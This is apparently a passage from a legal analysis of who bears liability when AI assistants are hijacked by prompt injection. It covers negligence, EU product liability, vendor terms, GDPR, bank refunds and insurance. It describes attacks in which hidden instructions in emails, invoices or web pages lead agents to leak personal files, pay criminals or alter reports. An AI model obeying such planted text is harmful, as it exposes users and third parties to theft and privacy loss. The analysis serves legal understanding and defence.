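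US federal courts will hear a case only if the claimant shows a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims only for those whose files the agency had sent to a third party. Our customer's file also went to a third party, which helps her case. A person whose data an assistant could have leaked, but didn't, would have a much weaker case.

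Some of her losses are therefore much easier to recover than others. She has the best chance of recovering the €4,000, which is a definite sum, though many courts restrict claims for purely financial loss against a company the victim had no dealings with. That restriction would weaken her claim against the vendor more than her claim against the firm. The fee for a new passport is a smaller loss of the same kind. Compensation for her worry about what the stranger may do next is the hardest to get. Her contract with the firm and data protection law may give her better claims for some of these losses.

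### Strict liability in the United States and England

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful, so the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. If an AI assistant counts as a product, this rule would greatly help a customer who has no contract with the vendor and can't see how it tested the assistant.

Haykel writes that American courts have usually classified standalone code and digital platforms as services rather than products, which has kept them outside product liability law. This has begun to change with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling let the case continue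 but did not find the chatbot defective.

The distinction between design and ideas should help victims of prompt injection. The customer objects to a design that let a stranger's email trigger the release of her file, not to anything the assistant said.

Winning would still be difficult. Even under strict liability for a defective design, the claimant in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which brings back most of the argument about breach. The alternative could be a version that holds outgoing files for approval, or one that can't search customers' records in the same session in which it reads outside mail, but it can't be a perfectly resistant model. The vendor would answer that customers want an assistant that works unattended. Protection can indeed make an assistant less useful. The design that stopped nearly all the attacks in Zhang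 and colleagues' tests completed only 13.3 per cent of ordinary tasks. A limited control on outgoing files would be much easier to defend as a reasonable alternative.

A warning to the firm might defeat a claim that the vendor failed to disclose the risk, but it usually doesn't excuse a dangerous design when a reasonable alternative was available.

Calo doubts that US courts will hold AI companies liable regardless of the precautions they took, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security. Lior thinks frontier AI companies are often best placed to carry primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying their models should bear a share if their own choices contributed to the harm.

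In England, the customer would probably have no strict liability claim. A&O Shearman explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will generally cover AI only when it forms part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats pure software.

### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, including software rented as a service, and expressly covers AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into effect through national law.

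Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which is awkward for assistants that launched years ago and change every month. A substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification arrives as an update. An update that let a summarising assistant send mail would probably qualify if the vendor's original risk assessment hadn't foreseen it, but a slightly better filter probably wouldn't.

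#### Who counts as a manufacturer

The vendor is the obvious manufacturer. The model provider can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the customer could then claim the full amount from either. But the provider has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The provider would argue that the model was acceptable until the vendor gave it access to a mailbox and a tool for sending email.

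A firm that only uses an assistant isn't normally its manufacturer. It can become one if it builds an assistant for its own use, puts its name on someone else's as if it had made it, or substantially modifies one and then makes it available or puts it into service. If the vendor is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative in the EU can also be liable.

The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a commercial assistant is liable for the software's defects.

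#### How it treats the vendor's defences

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so a vendor can't rely on its own users being unusually tolerant of risk. A customer can't prove a defect just by showing that a competitor's assistant is better.

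Several of the vendor's best arguments elsewhere fail under the directive:

- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A contract can't limit or exclude the vendor's liability to an injured person.
- A third party's act doesn't reduce the vendor's liability when a defect also caused the damage. The directive's introduction gives the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is exactly what the stranger did.
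- The vendor can't escape by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from software, or from missing security updates, within the vendor's control. A hosted assistant is nearly always within its control.

The vendor might try the state-of-the-art defence, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The lack of a fix for prompt injection doesn't satisfy this test, because the defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered. The industry has known about indirect prompt injection since 2023, and vendors' statements that it remains unsolved show that they know. The test also uses the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the particular vendor had read it. The defence might still work for a new kind of flaw in the surrounding software, though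 member states can remove it for certain types of product.

This doesn't make every successful injection a defect. The vendor can argue that the public isn't entitled to expect an assistant to resist every attack, just as nobody expects a front door to withstand every burglar. The directive gives no number, so a court would have to decide how much resistance people may expect from a product that handles their private files.

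Proving the defect should be easier than under ordinary negligence rules. If the customer presents a plausible claim, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive lists the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions.

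#### Leaked data and destroyed data

The customer in the invented case would still probably recover nothing under the directive. It compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive's introduction distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data and leaves leaks to data protection law. It adds that purely financial loss and breaches of privacy should not trigger liability by themselves.

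Small changes to the case therefore change the result:

| What the planted text causes | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The customer's file leaks, and nothing else happens | Not covered |
| A thief uses the leaked details to take €4,000 | Probably not covered, as purely financial loss |
| The leak causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly covered as personal injury |
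| The assistant deletes the firm's copy of her file | Not covered, because the firm uses the data professionally |
| A home user's assistant deletes family photos that have no backup | Covered |
| The same photos can be restored from a free backup | Usually no financial loss to compensate |
| An assistant turns on a boiler and damages the user's flat | Covered |

The claim for illness is the most doubtful, because a court would have to decide whether the customer was claiming for an injury caused by a defective product or, in substance, for a breach of privacy.

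Companies can't claim under the directive, which protects only natural persons. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* describes PocketOS, a company whose data an AI agent deleted in 2026. PocketOS recovered the data because its cloud provider had backups that the agent hadn't reached. Without those backups, the company would have had to seek compensation under its contracts or other parts of national law.

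The directive is strongest against attacks that destroy a private person's data or damage their home. It is weakest against data theft, the harm in most published demonstrations, including EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Grok attack. The EU left this gap deliberately because its data protection law has its own right to compensation. But that law mainly regulates organisations that process personal data, and the vendor that designed the assistant won't always be responsible for the leaked file.

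#### Other ways to pay the customer

Haykel discusses no-fault schemes, which would compensate people like this customer quickly, without establishing who was to blame or whether a product was defective. Such a scheme would suit an attack in which the criminal can't be traced and several companies blame each other. But unless contributions depended on risk, a vendor with a dangerous design might pay no more than a careful one. Haykel also considers giving companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. That might prevent some leaks, but the customer would bear the cost of the rest.

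*Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions another suggestion from legal scholars, a claim for unjust enrichment, which would let a court take profits a company made unfairly at other people's expense. The customer wouldn't need to put a monetary value on her lost privacy, but she would have to show which of the vendor's profits came from leaving out a safeguard. For one leaked file, that could be harder than proving the €4,000.

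## Liability under contracts, data protection and insurance

Most losses from prompt injection will probably never reach a court. The accountancy firm accepted its vendor's terms when it bought the assistant, and those terms may limit what it can recover even if the vendor was careless. The customer whose file leaked never accepted them, so they can't reduce what the firm owes her, but they do affect how much of that money the firm can recover from the vendor.

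### Vendors' terms for agents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all make the user or customer responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions its agents take, the content they share and the payments they make. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for "all Actions", and Microsoft (2025) makes them "solely responsible" for what the consumer version of Copilot does at their request. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms make business customers solely responsible for configuring and supervising agents and for everything the agents do.

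None of these clauses mentions an action that a stranger caused. Microsoft defines an action as something Copilot does "on your behalf at your request", so a user whose Copilot leaked a password could argue that the leak was neither on their behalf nor at their request. The argument is weaker against Anthropic, whose terms provide that a user's inputs may include third-party content.

The terms also cap damages. The table is based on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's terms, both for US consumers, and a summary of Google's general terms by Terms.Law (2026). The last column assumes a subscription that has run for a year.

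| Vendor | Most it will pay a user | Free user | User paying $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |

Microsoft's Copilot terms refer users to a separate services agreement for liability limits. All three caps are far below the €4,000 needed to cover the theft. Proving that Anthropic knew about prompt injection would help in a negligence claim, but its users might still be unable to recover more than the cap, because its exclusion applies even to foreseeable damage.

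Some users must also indemnify the vendor, which means covering its losses when somebody else makes a claim. Anthropic and Microsoft require this of all consumers, and OpenAI only of businesses and organisations. If a home user's assistant leaked a friend's letter and the friend sued Anthropic, its terms, read literally, would make the user pay for Anthropic's defence, even though the user was also a victim.

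Vendors accept some risk for business customers. OpenAI will indemnify them against claims that its models' output infringes a third party's intellectual property, with several exceptions. Its service terms include no similar indemnity for leaked data, and they exclude beta products from all indemnities. According to secureagentics, a newsletter on AI agent security, Anthropic's commercial customers must judge whether output is fit for their purpose and indemnify Anthropic against claims about how they use the output.

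The accountancy firm might get better terms from a vendor that builds on another company's model. Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI companies' terms in April 2026, notes that such a vendor can accept limited duties to its customers even when the model provider accepts none. A firm with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher cap on liability for data leaks, though the vendor would then carry a risk it couldn't pass to the model provider.

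US consumers who use OpenAI's services also agree to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days, though they can still go to small claims court. They can't bring a class action. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240, so a flaw that slightly harmed thousands of users might never lead to a public ruling.

### Warnings and approval clicks

*Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google's help page for its personal agent, gives an unusually clear warning about prompt injection. It explains that an email or website may contain instructions that the user can't see but the agent can. One example is an agent sending a user's Gmail messages to an outside service. Google has Spark ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending messages and making purchases, and restricts its browsing to sites relevant to the task. But Google calls the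 user's supervision "the most important way to protect against risk".

Supervising Spark is a lot to ask of users, because the product is meant to save them from having to watch it. Google's first suggested task for Spark is decluttering an inbox, which involves reading mail from strangers. Spark can also run tasks on a schedule, and Google acknowledges that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action. Anthropic similarly tells consumers not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy, but this is little help once an agent has sent an email.

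There is a reasonable case for leaving some of the risk with users. They choose which accounts to connect, and only they know whether a mailbox holds newsletters or medical records. A vendor charging $20 a month can't promise to cover every possible loss, and full compensation might make users careless.

These points are a better argument for limiting the vendor's liability than for making the user responsible for everything. The vendor knows how often attacks succeed, holds the logs and can change the product. It can also spread the cost across its users. If one user in 10,000 lost €4,000 each year, the vendor could reimburse every loss in full for €0.40 per user per year. A small excess, as in many insurance policies, would still give users a reason to take care.

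A warning can fairly shift risk to the user only if it tells them how to avoid the harm without giving up the product's main use. "Don't let the agent send mail unattended" meets this test if the agent is still useful when it needs approval to send mail. "Content may contain hidden instructions" does not, because the user has no way to find them.

Approval clicks need a similar test of whether a careful person, seeing only the information on the screen, would have refused. A careful person would refuse a request to send a passport scan to an unknown address. In the refund dispute that Zhang and colleagues tested, that person would probably approve $1,074.99, because the amount looks plausible and the approver can't see that it came from the buyer's evidence instead of the order record. The vendor could make the click more meaningful by showing where each important value came from.

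Microsoft's terms contain the broadest warning, that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only". ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports that Microsoft has agreed the wording needs an update. Even without an update, the warning would be a weak defence, because Microsoft lets people connect Copilot to their email and files.

### Where consumer law overrides the terms

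European consumers have much stronger protection than the US terms suggest. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has the same general test and also stops a business from excluding its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill.

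Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a digital service must have the security that consumers can reasonably expect, even if they provide personal data for the company's commercial use instead of paying money. The company can offer less only if it specifically tells the consumer which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. A warning on a help page wouldn't be enough, nor would a single tick box for the whole terms of service.

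A vendor might therefore add a separate box reading "This agent may obey instructions hidden in your email". That could defeat a claim that the service wasn't as promised, but not a product liability claim for a wrecked flat, because under the directive that governs product liability, a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, and Google doesn't yet offer Gemini Spark in those places. Courts are more likely to enforce the liability caps in the US. Under California law, which governs OpenAI's US terms, a company can't exclude liability for fraud or wilful injury, and courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. Customers claiming for ordinary carelessness are less likely to recover more than the cap. Wherever they are, businesses usually have less protection than consumers because they are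 legally expected to read what they sign.

### Data protection duties

The customer's best claim is probably under data protection law, since courts are reluctant to compensate worry in negligence claims and the EU's product liability directive doesn't cover data leaks. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

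The accountancy firm is the controller, because it decided to let an assistant read customers' files. The vendor is normally its processor, and the model provider may be a further processor working for the vendor. secureagentics reaches the same conclusion about UK organisations and describes a chief executive who mistakenly assumed he could hold the model provider responsible if an agent went wrong.

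A vendor's role can change with how it uses the data. If it trains its own models on the firm's mail, it chooses the purpose itself and so becomes a controller for that training. This could easily happen if an employee used a personal account for work, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms allow training on users' content unless the user opts out.

#### Security and compensation

Controllers and processors must take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a Bulgarian tax agency after hackers published its data. The court held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate. It also accepted that a person's fear that their data will be misused can be damage that deserves compensation.

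Both rulings help the customer. She has to show a breach of the GDPR, damage and a link between them, but the firm has to prove that its security was adequate. It would need to explain why an assistant that read strangers' mail could also search customers' files and send messages without approval. Showing that a criminal wrote the email would not be enough on its own. Her worry about the passport scan could count as damage if it was well founded, though she has to prove it and the compensation may be small.

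She could also claim against the vendor if it broke its own duties as a processor, for example by failing to secure the assistant. If the firm and the vendor are both responsible, either can be liable to her for the full amount, and whichever pays can then recover a share from the other. The cap in their contract may limit that recovery, but it doesn't bind her.

In a January 2026 report on AI agents, quoted by secureagentics, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to "demonstrate dynamic oversight" if they want to claim that they control what an agent does with personal data. But it thinks that making end users responsible for governance is "unlikely to be workable in all cases", and that suppliers may eventually have to build in controls before deployment. This conflicts with the vendors' terms, which leave supervision to the user. The ICO is only describing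 where the rules might go, so the firm can't yet rely on its view to shift the blame.

#### When a leak becomes a notifiable breach

A controller must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Under the EU version of the GDPR, regulators can fine a company that fails in these duties, or in the duty of security, up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

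The leaked tax return, bank details and passport clearly require both notices. The firm has to send them even if the vendor caused the leak, so it depends on the vendor for the facts while facing its own 72-hour deadline. A contract that requires the vendor to keep logs and hand them over quickly may help the firm more than a slightly higher damages cap.

A flaw that nobody has exploited is not a personal data breach under the GDPR, which defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A researcher who extracts a made-up document from a test mailbox has shown that a breach could happen, but hasn't caused one. If the test unexpectedly returns a real stranger's medical letter, there has been an unauthorised disclosure, and the controller has to assess it even if the researcher deletes the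 letter at once.

A flaw that was open for months and left few traces, as Varonis says CoSnitch did, is a difficult case. Possible access alone isn't a breach. But a controller that learns of such a flaw should investigate promptly, because regulators treat a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. If it can't tell whether data was compromised because it kept no useful logs, it may have nothing to report but may still have failed in its duty of security.

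The falsified financial report from Håkon Måløy's attack could also be a personal data breach if the figures included data about identifiable people, such as their salaries. Unlawful alteration of personal data counts as a breach, so an attack can trigger the 72-hour notification duty without leaking anything.

### Cybersecurity under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use or output. Where appropriate, the measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This rule fits prompt injection well but covers few of the assistants in this dispute.

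Under the AI Act, software that screens job applicants is usually high-risk, while a general mail assistant usually isn't. Some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web targeted this screening software. A rejected applicant might therefore be able to rely on the Act when the accountancy firm's customer can't, although the customer's loss is more serious.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, said these duties would start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

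Since 2 August 2025, the Act has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classifies as posing a systemic risk, to test their models against attacks and give them adequate cybersecurity protection. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later. One successful injection in a customer's product would probably not breach the protection duty, which is aimed largely at threats such as model theft. The testing duty is more relevant, because a provider that never measured resistance to planted instructions would have trouble showing that it had assessed an obvious risk.

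### Refunds when an agent pays a criminal

Vendors direct users to their banks when an agent's payment goes wrong. OpenAI tells users to raise errors promptly with "the relevant financial institution or payment provider", and Microsoft has a similar rule for disputed payments for purchases made through Copilot. Whether the bank must refund the money depends mainly on whether the user authorised the payment.

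The customer in the invented case has a fairly easy claim. A thief used her leaked details to take €4,000, and she neither made nor approved the payment. Under EU rules, her bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. In some cases the bank may make her bear up to €50 of the loss, but it can refuse to refund more than that only if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Her bank may therefore bear the loss first, and might then try to recover it from the firm.

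Liability is harder to determine when a hijacked agent makes the payment with the user's credentials. For example, an instruction planted in an invoice could make an agent that pays someone's household bills send €4,000 to a criminal.

US rules for electronic transfers protect a consumer when someone else starts a transfer without authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Prompt reporting usually limits the consumer's loss to $50. But the protection doesn't cover transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The bank would compare an AI agent with a relative who borrowed a card and overspent. The user would reply that an agent isn't a person, and that the transfer was really started by the criminal, who was never given the login. The user's reply seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but the wording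 gives the bank a serious argument. Credit cards have a separate $50 limit, which also depends on whether the use was authorized.

Under EU and UK law, whether a payment was authorised depends on whether the payer consented to it. A customer who let an agent pay household bills did not agree to pay a criminal, so they have a good case for a refund. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transaction, and a record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough. The bank's best defence would be that the customer was grossly negligent in giving an agent their password and security codes. This argument will be less persuasive if banks start offering ways to connect agents.

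The result changes again if the user approved the payment. European banks generally have to link a customer's approval of an online payment to a particular amount and payee. If the user saw both in the banking app and confirmed them, the payment was probably authorised, even if the agent had given a false reason for it. The user was then deceived into authorising the payment and would need a different rule to recover the money.

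Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, unless the consumer was grossly negligent. This rule would fit the attack on Bunq's assistant, in which the criminal uses the bank's own app to deceive the customer, if the customer were in the UK and then sent the money. It fits a payment made by an unattended agent poorly, because nobody deceived the account owner. That user would do better to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

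| How the money leaves | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses leaked bank details | Refund likely | Refund likely |
| An unattended agent pays with the user's credentials | Disputed | Good case, unless the user was grossly negligent |
| The user confirms the payee and amount after a false summary | Refund unlikely | Refund less likely in the EU, possible under the UK scheme |

### Whether insurance fills the gap

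If the firm has to compensate its customer, it will ask its insurers to pay. A US business typically has a general liability policy, which covers injuries, damaged property, and some other harms, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. It may also have an errors and omissions policy for professional mistakes and a cyber policy for attacks on its systems.

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. ISO, which writes standard forms for the industry, published them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives this account of what they remove:

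| Form | Cover it removes | An injection it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | An office assistant turns on a boiler and damages a neighbour's premises |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An assistant publishes private information about a customer |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a business's products or finished work | A smart-home company's assistant damages a buyer's flat |

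The examples in the last column are illustrations, and any real claim would depend on the whole policy. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system able to create "content or responses". This definition clearly covers a language model in an assistant.

The insurer must also show that the harm arose from the AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, and ISO's CG 35 08 both use the phrase "arising out of". US courts often read that phrase broadly, which would make it harder for a policyholder to argue that the harm arose from a criminal's email instead. The email also did its damage only because a model followed its instructions.

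The new forms may make little difference to cover for data leaks. Since 2014, insurers have had standard forms that exclude claims over the disclosure of personal information from general liability policies, so many firms had already lost that cover. The new forms matter more for physical damage, which general liability policies exist to cover and which prompt injection can now cause.

Insurers don't have to use the forms. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that more insurers were filing to use them, but that nobody yet knew how many would. Competition could discourage insurers from using them, because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to a business that uses AI everywhere.

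The accountancy firm's errors and omissions policy is a greater concern. Berkley, a US insurer, has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies and for those that cover company directors. Jones Day (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content or decisions. Many spam filters would meet this definition. If the firm's policy contained the exclusion, the firm could lose cover for an ordinary professional failure because an AI assistant played a part in it.

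#### Cyber policies

Cyber insurance is the natural cover for data stolen through prompt injection, and some insurers accept this. Coalition, a cyber insurer, gives the example of a hospital chatbot that leaks patients' health information after a prompt injection. It regards the leak as a security failure that calls for investigators, lawyers and notices to patients. Coalition also warns that a traditional policy may provide inadequate cover if its wording is unclear, though it has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells its own policies.

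The usual difficulty with insurance is how policies define the event that triggers payment. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most policies are triggered by something like unauthorised access, whereas an agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, ask whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. Almost the same question is disputed under US computer crime law, and depending on the answer, a firm could lose its cover even if it had done nothing unusual.

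The firm is in a better position than a company whose agent misbehaves on its own, because an outside attacker acted maliciously. The head of Armilla, which insures AI risks, said in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal that the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker". The insurer QBE said that a cyber policy still covers losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Most insurers were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions.

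Explicit cover for AI losses may still be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that cyber policies often cap payouts for AI losses far below the headline amount. A firm with €5 million of cyber cover could have only a fraction of that for losses caused by its AI assistant.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found a stated or arguable position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers appeared to offer cover in 53 per cent of these and excluded it in 20 per cent, while the wording was unclear in the rest. The 53 per cent figure is an upper bound, because the researchers counted a risk as covered if the marketing material named it, and actual contracts may be narrower.

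Eight products appeared to cover the disclosure of sensitive information. No product expressly covered or excluded the combination of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Leung and colleagues think that companies should remove one of the three before relying on insurance, and that insurers should check for the combination when deciding whom to cover. A sensible insurer might then make a safer set-up a condition of payment, which vendors' terms don't do.

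Insurers also worry that one flaw could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a €50,000 leak. If the leaks are independent, it will average 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120, and pay out roughly €4 million to €6 million. If all the firms use the same assistant and one flaw exposes them together, it might pay nothing for decades and then €500 million in a single year. The average cost is the same, but an insurer that had set its prices for independent leaks could go bankrupt.

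Attackers can send the same text to every company that uses a particular assistant, so prompt injection could cause losses at many of an insurer's customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such accumulated losses, and Claims Journal reports that parts of the insurance industry are discussing exclusions for them. A firm could be insured against a leak that affects only that firm, but not against one that affects everyone using the same assistant.
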